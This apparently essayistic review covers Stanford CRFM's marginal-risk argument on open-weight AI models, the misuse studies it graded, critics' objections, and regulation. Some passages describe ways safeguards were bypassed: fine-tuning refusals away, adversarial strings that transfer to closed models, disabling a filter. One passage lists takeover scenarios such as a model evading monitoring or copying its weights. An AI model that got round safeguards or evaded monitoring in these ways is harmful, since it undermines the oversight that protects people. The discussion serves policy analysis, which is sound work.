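# Stanford CRFM's Position on Open-Weight AI Models

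## What CRFM argues and how its marginal-risk test works

A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Chatbots and image generators run on such models. A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds to an input. Some developers keep the weights private and offer the model through an app or a paid interface. Others publish the weights online, so anyone can download them, run the model on their own computers and alter it. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether developers should publish the weights of powerful models, largely because nobody can recall the weights once others have copied them.

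Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), part of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), is well known for its position on open models. Roughly, the position is that governments should judge these models by the risk they add to a world that already has closed models and web search, and that in 2024 the evidence of added risk was too thin to justify restricting most of them. The people who have argued for it most often are Percy Liang, CRFM's director; Rishi Bommasani, its society lead; and Kevin Klyman, who took a job at Google in October 2025. They have usually written with Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton. All five speak for themselves and not for their employers, so "CRFM's position" is shorthand for what their papers have in common.

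### Where the line between open and closed falls

*Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a seven-point scale of model release, from fully closed to fully open. At the closed end, Google DeepMind kept Flamingo entirely in-house. Further along, OpenAI let outside developers query GPT-4 and fine-tune GPT-3.5, which means training it further on their own examples. Meta went further and published the weights of Llama 2. At the open end, the research group EleutherAI published the weights, data and code of GPT-NeoX with no restrictions on use.

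The authors then cut this scale in one place. If the public can download the weights, the model is open, whatever the developer does with the data and code; every other model is closed. A licence with conditions does not change the classification. Meta restricted the use of Llama 2 by firms with more than 700 million monthly users, and Llama 2 still counts as open. (CRFM's term is "open foundation model"; "open-weight model" means the same thing and is harder to misread.)

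The main paper, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), keeps this definition. It calls the two-way split "reductive, but useful", and defends it on the ground that publishing weights is irreversible, while a closed developer can at least in theory cut off a user who does harm. The paper has 25 authors, only five of whom are at Stanford, from 16 organisations in total. It appeared on 27 February 2024, while the US government was collecting comments on the subject.

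By then, earlier releases had provided some evidence about the risks. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages during 2019 because it feared the model would be used for disinformation, and it reported no evidence of misuse during the rollout. In August 2022 Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with filters against sexual content. Users soon bypassed the filters, and pornographic offshoots spread, some of them depicting real people. In March 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA models to approved researchers only, and the weights leaked almost immediately.

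### Five properties that cut both ways

Kapoor and colleagues list five ways in which open-weight models differ from closed ones. More people get access to them, and users can customise them more deeply and run them on their own hardware. The developer cannot withdraw a model once it is released, and cannot easily monitor or moderate its use. The paper derives both the benefits and the risks of open-weight models from these differences, which makes it hard to accept the benefits and dismiss the risks.

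Researchers have used customisation to build better Thai-language models, but malicious users can use it to train away the refusals that the developer built in. Closed developers who sell fine-tuning face a similar problem. A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model locally without sending confidential records to an outside company. In Tech Brew's *Stanford researcher sees finance, medicine benefiting from open-source AI*, Bommasani reported hearing from colleagues at Stanford's hospital that this matters a great deal. But the developer can't monitor a model that runs on a private machine. If the model runs on a dedicated hosting service instead, the host knows which models it is serving and could help the developer watch for abuse.

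Published weights stay available, so scientists can use them to repeat experiments. This may be impossible with closed models, because their developers regularly retire old ones. But a published model that turns out to be dangerous also stays available.

From these properties the authors draw five benefits, and they attach a caveat to nearly all of them:

- Open weights spread the power to decide what a model may say. A closed developer makes that decision alone, for everyone.
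- They help innovation, because firms can adapt a model to their own data. Open developers, however, rarely see the user feedback and interaction logs that closed developers use to improve their products.
- They speed up science, and some research on the inner workings and security of models is impossible without them. They are not enough for all research. To find out whether a model amplifies the biases in its training data, a researcher needs the training data.
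- They allow outside scrutiny, but they do not reveal where the data came from, who laboured on it or how much energy the training used.
- They lessen the dependence of many products on one model, and may weaken the hold of a few firms on the market. They are unlikely to do much about the concentrated market for chips, and training is still expensive: the authors put the cost of the Llama 2 series at about $6 million in computing time.

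The evidence for the economic benefits is not very strong. Kapoor and colleagues concede that the size of these benefits was "largely undocumented" and that some may never appear if firms choose models mainly for their quality. Later in 2024, Bommasani told Tech Brew that prices for using both open and closed models were falling, probably because open alternatives existed. That is plausible, but it is an observation about the market and doesn't measure what openness caused. Some of the claimed benefits would also fail the strict standard of proof that a reader might apply to critics of open models.

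### The six steps

Marginal risk is the risk that an open-weight model adds beyond closed models and existing technology. A chatbot that explains how to do something harmful adds little risk if a search engine finds the same explanation in a minute. Kapoor and colleagues based their test on threat modelling, a method from computer security. They apply it to one misuse vector, or specific way of doing harm, at a time. Phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or installing malware, illustrate each step of the test.

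1. Identify the threat. The analyst says who would do what, and with what resources. A lone fraudster who uses a model to write personalised emails is a different threat from a state agency.
2. Establish the existing risk without open models. Fraudsters already send phishing emails, so the analyst needs to know how many succeed and how much damage they do.
3. Establish the existing defences. Email providers scan messages and their senders' traffic, and operating systems warn users about malicious downloads.
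4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Do open models get more harmful emails past those defences than fraudsters managed before, or than they could manage with a closed model?
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the new risk. Providers can improve their filters, perhaps with the help of AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve and how quickly criminals will adapt.

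The fourth step matters most. In it, an analyst compares an open model either with the world as it is or with the same model behind a paid interface. The second comparison requires checking how well the interface's safeguards work, since users can often talk a closed model out of its refusals too. CRFM insists on this check because it thinks people tend to assume that closed release is safe.

Steps three and five widen the range of remedies. An analyst who traces the whole chain from the model to the harm may find that the best place to intervene is well after the model, for example in an email filter. Such an intervention works whether the fraudster used an open model, a closed model or no model at all.

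The paper acknowledges several limits of the test. It provides no way to weigh marginal risk against marginal benefit, so a developer cannot use it alone to decide whether to release a model. It covers only known risks, not "unknown unknowns". It can show that a model developer and a social media platform ought to coordinate, but it cannot make them do so. The paper also sets aside scenarios in which AI systems themselves take over, which it treats as speculative.

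### Seven studies, six of them incomplete

To assess earlier research, Kapoor and colleagues picked one study for each of seven misuse vectors and graded it on every step. The grades below follow the reasons in their appendix.

| Misuse vector | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Marginal risk | Ease of defence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | full | partial | none | none | partial | none |
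| Cyberattack (malware) | partial | none | partial | none | partial | none |
| Disinformation | full | partial | none | none | partial | full |
| Bioweapons | full | none | partial | none | none | none |
| Voice-cloning scams | full | partial | partial | partial | partial | full |
| Non-consensual intimate imagery | full | partial | none | partial | partial | none |
| Child sexual abuse material | full | full | full | full | full | full |

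Most of the studies describe a threat well, but four of the seven have nothing in the fourth column of grades. Musser's 2023 study of disinformation is typical. It shows that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but it leaves out the cost of distributing it through fake accounts that platforms keep deleting. Kapoor and colleagues think that cost is likely to be far larger than the cost of writing.

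The only complete study is Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff (2023), on computer-generated child sexual abuse material. As a baseline, they found that photorealistic generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums they examined. They reviewed the legal defences and the lists of known images that platforms use to block copies. They then described the risks that open models add. Offenders can train a model on a real victim's likeness, victimising the child again. People caught with genuine material can claim that it is artificial. Moderators and police must sift through a growing number of realistic fakes to find children who need rescue. The researchers also traced most of the generated material to Stable Diffusion and related models, whose users had switched off the watermarking.

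Kapoor and colleagues warn that an incomplete grade means only that a study does not, on its own, show that open models increase the risk to society, not that the study is flawed. In a plain-language summary, Stanford HAI's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), they add that low marginal risk today does not prove that the risk will stay low.

Both caveats matter because "six out of seven failed" is easy to misuse. Seven studies, one per topic, are not a survey of the literature. A study also did not have to compare open models with anything to be graded on that comparison, and the voice-cloning paper dates from 2019, before most of the models in dispute existed. The exercise establishes only that prominent warnings about open models had mostly lacked the comparison that the policy question depends on.

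### The test applied to intimate imagery

The paper also applies the test to two examples. It finds that the marginal risk is low for the automated discovery of software flaws but high for digitally altered sexual images of real people made without their consent.

The threat comes from individuals and from groups on sites such as Reddit and Telegram, who make sexualised images of people they know and of public figures. The existing risk was serious. Abusers had long used Photoshop for this purpose, and a single Telegram bot, using older and cruder techniques than foundation models, had produced more than 100,000 such images of women. Some abusers used the images for extortion. Existing defences did little to stop people from creating the images, because the software runs on ordinary consumer devices. They were somewhat better at limiting distribution, because the non-profit StopNCII coordinates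 the removal of known images across platforms.

Kapoor and colleagues documented how open models made this worse. A user can fine-tune an open image generator to depict a particular person, and people with no skill can then use the fine-tuned model, which was never true of Photoshop. Users can also easily remove guardrails from open generators, whereas developers of closed ones can enforce them. Real cases had followed, including one in a Spanish town where the victims were teenage girls. The paper concluded that open models pose "considerable marginal risk" in this area and that good defences look hard to build.

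So the test can come out against open models. The intimate-imagery study in the table received an incomplete grade even though the risk is real. It showed that open models were driving the growth of "undressing" services but did not compare them with closed models or Photoshop. CRFM's paper reached its own finding by adding other evidence.

They did not recommend restricting weights in response to this finding. Image generators run on a phone or a laptop, and copies are everywhere, so they judged that stopping the models from spreading was generally unfeasible. They thought cracking down on versions tailored for abuse, and on the distribution of the images, was feasible and warranted. In a post on the 2023 brief, *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, Kapoor and Narayanan had given the example of CivitAI, a model-sharing site that let users offer bounties for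 pornographic models of real people. Such a site is an obvious place to intervene. Bommasani likewise told Tech Brew that lawmakers might address abuse imagery with specific measures instead of rules for all models.

This is sensible advice about models that are already out, but it is less reassuring as a way to decide about the next one. The evidence in step four accumulated over the two years after people began using these models, and by then they could not be recalled, for the reason given in step five. That evidence came too late to help decide whether Stability AI should publish the weights. Kapoor and Narayanan saw part of this problem, and in the same post they call for investment in early-warning indicators of future risks.

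### Does openness bring transparency?

Transparency is the one claimed benefit that CRFM researchers have measured repeatedly. They and colleagues at Princeton and MIT publish an index that scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. These cover the "upstream" resources used to build a model (data, labour, computing power), the model itself, and its "downstream" use.

The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), covered three open developers (Meta, Hugging Face and Stability AI) and seven closed ones. The open developers did better in every domain. On average, they satisfied 53% of the upstream indicators, compared with 9% for the closed developers. The gap was smaller for indicators about the model itself (51% to 39%) and smallest for downstream indicators (49% to 43%). Open developers also led on 15 of 23 narrower topics.

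However, closed developers led on seven topics, including risks, mitigations and usage policy, which matter most to anyone worried about misuse. The index also cautioned that three well-resourced companies could not be taken to represent open developers in general, and the next editions confirmed this.

In *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the median open developer scored only 5.5 points higher than the median closed one. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), revised the indicators and scored 13 companies. The five open developers again scored higher on average, both overall and in each domain. Of these five, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points out of 100, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more prominent, averaged 30. The mean for all 13 companies was about 41.

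The contrast is starker on risks and mitigations. Wan and colleagues gave Alibaba no points on either. Meta scored 20% on risks and nothing on mitigations, and DeepSeek scored 20% on both. Anthropic and OpenAI, both closed, scored 60% on risks and 80% on mitigations. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) states in a heading that openness "correlates with—but isn't sufficient for—transparency". Stanford University (2025) warned in its account of the results that the average is easily misunderstood.

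The original finding therefore still holds on average. But policymakers can no longer infer from it that a company which publishes its weights will also tell the public how it built the model and what it did about the dangers, as they might want to.

### The position in 2025 and 2026

CRFM's leaders have responded by asking for more openness. In the Air Street Press interview *Percy Liang on truly open AI*, Liang declined to call Llama 3 and Mixtral "open-source." He considers them open-weight models, because "open-source" requires complete information about the data and the code that processed it. Liang has since tried to show that this can be done. *Marin* (Liang, 2026), an invited talk at a machine-learning conference in April, was about a platform for developing foundation models entirely in the open. Liang is also listed as a supporter of The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open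 models. None of this suggests that CRFM's leaders have changed their minds about releasing weights.

The most explicit recent statement comes from CRFM's parent institute, Stanford HAI. In *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (August 2026), HAI director James Landay responded to an open letter in which Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other companies warned the US government against premature restrictions on open-weight models. Landay agreed with the instinct behind the letter but called weights without data and code mere "open distribution". HAI's standard is the top tier of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which requires developers to release the code, the tools and either the training data or an auditable account of it. Landay also argued that closed models are not inherently safer, because they can fail or be breached in ways that outsiders cannot detect.

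In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues treated missing data and code as a caveat to the benefits of open weights. By 2026 it was the main complaint of both Liang and Landay, though Landay does not speak for CRFM. The position on risk has changed less. Kapoor and colleagues wrote when Llama 2 was a leading open model, and they expected the answers to change as models improved. Landay's statement describes Chinese open-weight models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, as close to the best American systems, but it does not apply the six steps of the marginal-risk test to them.

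## The objection from catastrophic misuse

CRFM's test works best for harms that happen often and leave a record, such as phishing or abusive images. Some critics of open release worry more about harms that might happen only once, such as an engineered pandemic or a crippling attack on a country's infrastructure. They doubt anyone will have much evidence of such a harm before it occurs.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) set out this worry in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, three months before CRFM's main paper. They conceded that open release had so far brought substantial net benefits, and that the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the level at which the worst harms become possible. But they thought it prudent to assume that the next generation might reach it.

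They argue that openness in ordinary software helps defenders more than attackers, because outsiders find bugs and developers fix them. They expect the opposite for very capable models. Anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards (deleting one line of code was enough to disable Stable Diffusion's safety filter) and can train the model to do new things. Flaws in a model are slow to find and hard to fix, and nobody can make users install the fixed version. They conclude that some future models should stay closed, at least at first, while developers try staged releases or controlled access for researchers.

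Seger and colleagues also describe how open weights can weaken the safeguards of closed models. Researchers used the weights of two open models to generate strings of characters that make a model comply with harmful requests, and the same strings worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude. This complicates the fourth step of CRFM's test, in which the analyst may compare an open model with a closed one. If open weights help people bypass a closed model's safeguards, they are part of the reason the closed model looks worse in that comparison.

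Their paper is the malware study in CRFM's table. Kapoor and colleagues faulted it for giving no evidence that open models had contributed to cyberattacks, and for not comparing open models with the web or with closed models. The second criticism is fair, but the first is a little unfair because the paper was a forecast and couldn't cite incidents that hadn't happened yet.

### A hackathon without a web-only group

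The bioweapons study in the same table, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023), is an experiment with 17 people recruited around MIT, from complete non-experts to graduate students in biology. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, helped conceive the study and drafted the paper. Participants had one to three hours to find out how someone might obtain a dangerous historical virus, to which most people today have some immunity. They questioned two versions of Llama 2, one with Meta's safeguards and one with the safeguards removed by further training. The researchers told participants to state their pretended malicious intentions openly, and 11 of the 17 did so consistently.

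The safeguarded model almost always refused, while the altered one nearly always tried to help. All but one of the participants found the altered model much more useful. Nobody obtained all the information needed, though one person came close. Removing the safeguards cost about $200, while training the model cost several million dollars.

Every participant in the study had both models and could also search online, and no group used only the web. The experiment therefore shows fairly well what happens when somebody removes a model's safeguards, but it can't establish what the model added beyond a search engine, which is what CRFM wants to know.

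Gopal and colleagues anticipated the objection. They argue that even if the information is available elsewhere, a model gathers it in one place, explains it to non-experts and makes a plan look feasible, and that people are more likely to attempt things that look easy. That is plausible, but they could have tested it with a web-only group, for instance by measuring how much time the models saved. Their own observations are mixed, since participants wasted considerable time on facts and references that the models had made up.

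Two studies from early 2024 did make the comparison, one by Mouton and colleagues at the research organisation RAND and one by Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI. Kapoor and colleagues report in a footnote that neither found a significant increase in access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. They add that information may not be the main barrier, in which case controls on later steps towards an attack could matter more. These were the best available answers to Gopal and colleagues at the time. But a non-significant result does not prove there was no effect, and both studies tested models that are now very old.

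Anthropic, however, was already warning about misuse in 2023. Seger and colleagues recount that it tested its model Claude with biosecurity experts and concluded that a model without safeguards could help an attacker more than the internet alone could. Anthropic thought the effect was probably small then but might become substantial within two to three years.

Models have since become much better at biology. In August 2025 OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. The best models of the time were within five points of the estimated score of human experts. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that models outperform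 PhD-level experts on open-ended questions, writing protocols and laboratory troubleshooting.

These tests evaluate models alone, whereas an uplift study compares people who have a model with people who have only the web. A high score shows that the expertise is in the model, but not that a novice could use it to build a working weapon, which also depends on materials, equipment and manual skill. Still, the results weaken the reply that a chatbot only repeats what a search engine finds, because web pages are not much help in working out why a particular experiment failed. The extra risk of open models over closed ones remains unsettled, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists it among the field's uncertainties, citing CRFM's paper.

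The $200 figure is also out of date, but in the other direction, because the largest open-weight models now need substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore expect well-resourced attackers, rather than lone amateurs, to pose most of the risk from lowered barriers at the frontier.

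### Waiting for evidence

If the evidence is incomplete, governments and developers still have to decide what to do in the meantime. Seger and colleagues point out that open release cannot be undone. Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made the same point to the US government in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024). He added that people may discover a model's dangerous abilities, or unlock them with new techniques, long after its release. Wrongly withholding a model is therefore easier to correct than wrongly releasing it, because the developer can still publish it later.

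CRFM accepts that release is irreversible, which is why it draws the line between open and closed models where it does. But irreversibility makes a mistake permanent without making one more likely. Every harmless open model was also released irreversibly, so if irreversibility were enough to rule out release, it would have ruled those out too. We need evidence to distinguish dangerous models from the rest. The critics agree. Seger and colleagues ask for rigorous risk assessments, and Withers wants claims about both benefits and risks tested empirically where possible.

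The disagreement is about what kind of evidence is enough. For a rare catastrophe, a record of past incidents is close to useless, because the first incident may be the catastrophe. Tests of what a model can do, and trials of what people can do with it, can be run before any incident occurs. CRFM's six steps do not exclude such evidence, though its two worked examples rely heavily on whether misuse had already occurred.

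A related objection is that evidence about current models is a poor guide to future ones. Gopal and colleagues thought that existing models were arguably not yet too dangerous to release, but said without qualification that future ones would be. CRFM's answer is to repeat the analysis as models improve, which is reasonable because forecasts go wrong in both directions. Withers expected rising costs and growing secrecy to widen the gap between open and closed models. But Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026.

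The gap does give CRFM's answer some practical support. Closed models usually reach a new ability first, so governments and developers can see what open models will be able to do four months later. But this helps only if someone can gather the evidence in that time, and the evidence on intimate imagery took about two years to build up. Repeating the analysis is therefore a good reply only if it is based on tests of new closed models, with people as well as on benchmarks, and is done without waiting for reports of harm.

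### Many small steps

CRFM's general approach is widely accepted. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review of the evidence, refers to a "high-level consensus" that the risks of openness should be judged by marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* keeps the idea but warns that small increases in risk can add up to a large one. This warning is probably the closest that those who worry about severe risks have come to replying directly to CRFM's paper.

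Suppose, for example, that the chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% a year, and that a regulator approves any open model that raises the current chance by no more than 15%. Ten developers then release models one after another, each raising the current chance by 10%. The regulator approves all ten because each is within the limit. But the chance rises to 1.1% after the first release, 1.21% after the second, and about 2.6% after the tenth, more than double the original. If the regulator had compared every release with the original 1%, it would have refused the second.

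How strongly this objection applies to CRFM's position depends on the baseline. In their second step, Kapoor and colleagues ask for the existing risk "absent open foundation models". An analyst who takes this literally compares the tenth release with a world that has no open models, and so still counts the increases from earlier releases. But they also allow comparisons with closed models, which keep improving, and with any other relevant reference point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a looser baseline of "existing models or other technologies", which includes all the open models already released, so the objection applies to it in full.

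OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b illustrates the problem. It did about as well on the biology test as open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, so it added little to what was already available. But all of these models were a large step up from the open models of 2023.

The moving baseline has a good defence. If nine dangerous models have already spread, refusing the tenth does not remove them, and a regulator should know how little a refusal would achieve. The fixed baseline is better for measuring the total risk openness has created and deciding whether to act before the next release. An analyst could easily report both. CRFM's six steps do not include a running total, and adding one would answer most of this objection.

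### Unknown risks and AI takeover

Kapoor and colleagues admit that their test leaves out unknown risks and AI takeover, which they call speculative. The last objection concerns these omissions. Seger and colleagues also list some takeover scenarios that they call more speculative, such as a model evading monitoring, acquiring money and computing power, or copying its own weights. They include these scenarios because the harm could be extreme.

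Tse and colleagues give a different reason for leaving out takeover. Their framework, published in November 2026 by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, does not cover loss of control over AI because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. This marginal-risk argument is better than calling the scenario speculative. A closed model could escape control too, but the argument is not conclusive, because a company can shut down a dangerous closed model, at least while it still controls the servers, whereas no one can shut down thousands of private copies of an open one.

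No test can measure risks that nobody has thought of, but a developer can leave a safety margin for them. Tse and colleagues set their warning levels more cautiously for open models, because these models lack most of the controls that might catch a problem later. They also confine their framework to models near the frontier, so that small open models avoid the extra burden. Within that group, they consider where people will use a model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do and how well society could cope. The framework recognisably builds on CRFM's approach and adds a safety margin.

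In August 2026, the safety nonprofit SaferAI tested Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.2 on tasks involving cyberattacks and dual-use biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of them.

### The cybersecurity example, then and now

Cybersecurity is the best place to check CRFM's reasoning against later events, because Kapoor and colleagues worked through the example of using AI to find software flaws automatically and wrote down their assumptions.

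Attackers had used automated tools to find software flaws for years, and some of those tools were free. Attackers also have a natural advantage because they need only one working flaw, while defenders must guard against all of them. Defenders respond by layering protections, looking for flaws themselves and paying outsiders who report them. The authors knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully automated the search for flaws with an open model. It was also unclear whether closed models would be safer, because security engineers routinely look for flaws in code, and a company that monitors its users can't easily tell who is planning an attack. When the authors gave ChatGPT and Llama 2 code with a known flaw, both models spotted it.

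They judged the marginal risk to be low and expected AI to help defenders, who have better access to their own systems. Their judgement depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and investing in using them, and on the balance between attack and defence not changing dramatically as models improved.

By late 2026 criminals were using open models. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers use programs, many built for security testing, that let AI agents carry out an attack. They combine these programs with cheap open models or with closed models bought through illegal resellers. One such program, Artex, was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission. The agents are cheap to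 run, and they work faster and search more thoroughly than people. For now they are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect.

This shows that open models contribute to real attacks, but not how many of those attacks would have happened without them. An attacker who could not download a model might have bought access to a closed one from a reseller instead, and the NCSC's warning mentions both routes without a figure for either. Closed products can also make attacks easier. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes how Anthropic's Claude Code writes and runs attack scripts on demand. The two routes differ because a company can cut off a resold account once it finds it. The marginal risk of open models lies in that difference, and nobody seems to have measured it.

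The NCSC also said that the weaknesses under attack were not new and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. This supports CRFM's preference for downstream interventions, or defences placed after the model. But the victims are mostly organisations that have not adopted basic defences, and an agent that is cheap to run and works continuously can find many more of them. Open models can therefore add risk without giving anyone a new ability.

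The evidence on the first assumption moderately favours CRFM. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the lag of open behind closed models in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Defenders who use the best closed models are that far ahead of attackers who rely on open ones, and some defenders do use them. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes a month-long project in which nine government organisations spent £13,000 in usage fees to search their systems with frontier models. They fixed every critical weakness they found and saw no sign that anyone had exploited them.

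The lag is limited evidence because it measures what models can do on tests, and an average can hide large differences between tasks. Lawfare describes an evaluation in which the open model Kimi 2.5 competed well with closed models on structured security tasks but was worse at finding and exploiting flaws, which is the subject of CRFM's example. A short lag means that an open model adds little ability to what closed models already offer, but also that people whom a closed developer would refuse or ban get that ability sooner.

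Sometimes a lead of several months does not help. Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. A published fix reveals where the flaw is, so the delay that matters here is between publishing the fix and delivering it. This was a demonstration by researchers, but it shows that security updates, which defenders rely on, can also help attackers.

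The other two assumptions look weaker. Defenders may have better models but be unable to use them as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little when an agent makes a mistake, whereas a hospital that lets an agent change its systems might lose them. The summary of the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* states that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers but can still do much with it. According to Martin, the agency's David Chismon expects AI to favour attackers, at least in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

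There are signs of progress in defence too. Martin (2026) notes in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, his report on the NCSC's annual review, that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. Early in November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. The warning about AI-assisted attacks came three weeks later, though these attacks mostly exploited old kinds of weakness.

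CRFM's low rating was a sensible reading of the evidence in February 2024, but it is not safe to reuse it for the models of late 2026. The sixth step of CRFM's assessment lists the conditions on which the rating depended, and at least one is now in serious doubt. In December the NCSC called recent progress "a major step change" in AI's offensive ability. The balance between attack and defence would stay the same only if defenders had gained about as much, and the NCSC does not expect them to in the short term.

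## The dispute over licensing, liability and compute thresholds

Most of the rules proposed in 2023 for regulating powerful AI models did not mention open weights and applied to every developer. In their December 2023 brief on governing open models, Bommasani and colleagues argued that several of these rules would nonetheless burden open developers most, because complying would require controlling what users do with a model after its release. Open developers are also more likely to lack money than the largest AI companies, most of which keep their models closed.

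A shorter version appeared in *Science* in October 2024. The brief had called disproportionate damage to open developers "likely", but in *Science* Bommasani and colleagues wrote only that some proposals "may" cause it.

### Liability and watermarking

Under a liability rule, a developer pays when somebody uses a model to harm others. A closed developer can limit this exposure by refusing requests, keeping logs and banning customers. Some closed developers are confident enough to promise to cover copyright claims against their customers. An open developer loses these controls once people have downloaded the weights. A stranger can retrain the model to produce illegal images, and a broad liability rule would make the original developer pay for the harm. Bommasani and colleagues feared that developers would stop publishing weights in response.

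The brief does not go into kinds of liability, but the objection is much stronger against strict liability than against negligence. Under strict liability, a developer is liable if its model caused the harm, however careful it was, so an open developer could do little to protect itself except keep the weights private. Under negligence, a developer is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care, and an open developer can take care before release, for example by testing what the model does once somebody has removed its safeguards.

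The paper also describes a perverse incentive to keep training data secret. Copyright holders sued Stability AI over its use of the LAION datasets, which are public. A company that trained on the same data without disclosing it would run less risk of a lawsuit. The paper suggests more regulation as a remedy, requiring every developer to disclose its data so that secrecy would no longer be an advantage.

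Watermarking puts a hidden signal into a model's output so that software can later recognise it as machine-made. By late 2023 the White House, Canada, China and the G7 had all promoted this or similar techniques. But the watermarks available for language models did not survive fine-tuning, and they worked only if the user ran the model in a prescribed way, so the developer of an open model could not make users keep them. The authors thought it more promising to attach records of origin to genuine content, since this needs cooperation only from honest people. Such records would help a newspaper prove that a photograph is real, but would do much less for the victim of a fake.

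### Licensing

Licensing requires a developer to get government permission before training or releasing certain models. Bommasani and colleagues objected that the proposals covered models that take a great deal of computing power to train, while the best-documented harms, abusive images of children and of non-consenting adults, came from image generators that take far less, so those generators would not have needed a license.

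This is correct, but few supporters of licensing claimed otherwise. Supporters mainly worried about biological weapons, cyberattacks and other severe harms from the most capable models. A rule that misses one harm may still work well against another, and a legislature can pass more than one rule.

The practical objections are stronger. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a law review article that first circulated in 2023, examined whether governments could run disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing schemes. Bommasani and Liang were among its 11 authors. A licensing body would need staff, clear criteria for who has to apply, and standards for testing models before release. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, Stanford HAI's summary of the article, estimated that setting this up would take months, if not years. Guha and colleagues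 also warned that licensing could make the public less safe. Small organisations would struggle with the cost, some useful safety research would not happen, and a few rich companies would gain market power.

However, they conceded that many of these concerns also apply to disclosure, registration and auditing. Since CRFM researchers support mandatory disclosure and, for the most important models, audits, the difficulty of building an agency can't be a decisive argument against only licensing. Licensing differs because a slow or incompetent regulator delays the release itself, whereas a badly handled disclosure form mostly wastes time.

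### A duty that open developers cannot meet

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, released a one-page framework for an AI law. It proposed an independent body to license developers of advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, a company would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, govern its data and report incidents. People harmed by a model could sue the company, and providers would have to watermark deepfakes or disclose them by other technical means. The framework made no special provision for open weights.

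Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave the fullest argument for rules of this kind in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Their argument covers "frontier" models, meaning foundation models capable enough that they might endanger public safety. These models are hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers find it hard to prevent misuse of a model already in use, and it is hard to stop the abilities from spreading. Publishing the weights makes the last two problems considerably worse.

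They proposed that governments and experts set safety standards, that developers register and report to regulators, and that somebody enforce the standards, possibly through licences. Their first set of standards had four parts:

- Developers assess the risks before deployment.
- Outsiders examine how the model behaves.
- The results decide whether and how the developer deploys the model.
- Developers keep watching for new information about the model's abilities and uses, and respond to it.

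An open developer can meet the first three. The fourth is difficult because a developer who discovers a dangerous ability six months after publishing the weights can warn people but can't withdraw the model.

CRFM's researchers conclude from this that such a duty is badly designed for open models. Supporters of licensing can reply that the duty serves a purpose, and that a developer's inability to respond to a serious danger after release may be a reason not to release the weights. They can add that a carmaker would not be excused from recalling faulty brakes because it had kept no record of its customers.

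I find this reply convincing for models that might cause a catastrophe, but much weaker for the great majority, which could not. A watermarking duty that applied to every language model would in effect ban harmless open ones, and determined users of closed models can often remove the watermark too, for instance by rewording the text. Several of the paper's authors also worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which sell closed models and could gain from rules that open rivals cannot meet. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but it makes the scope of any such rule important. Regulators need some way to identify the few models that deserve heavy duties.

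### Counting operations

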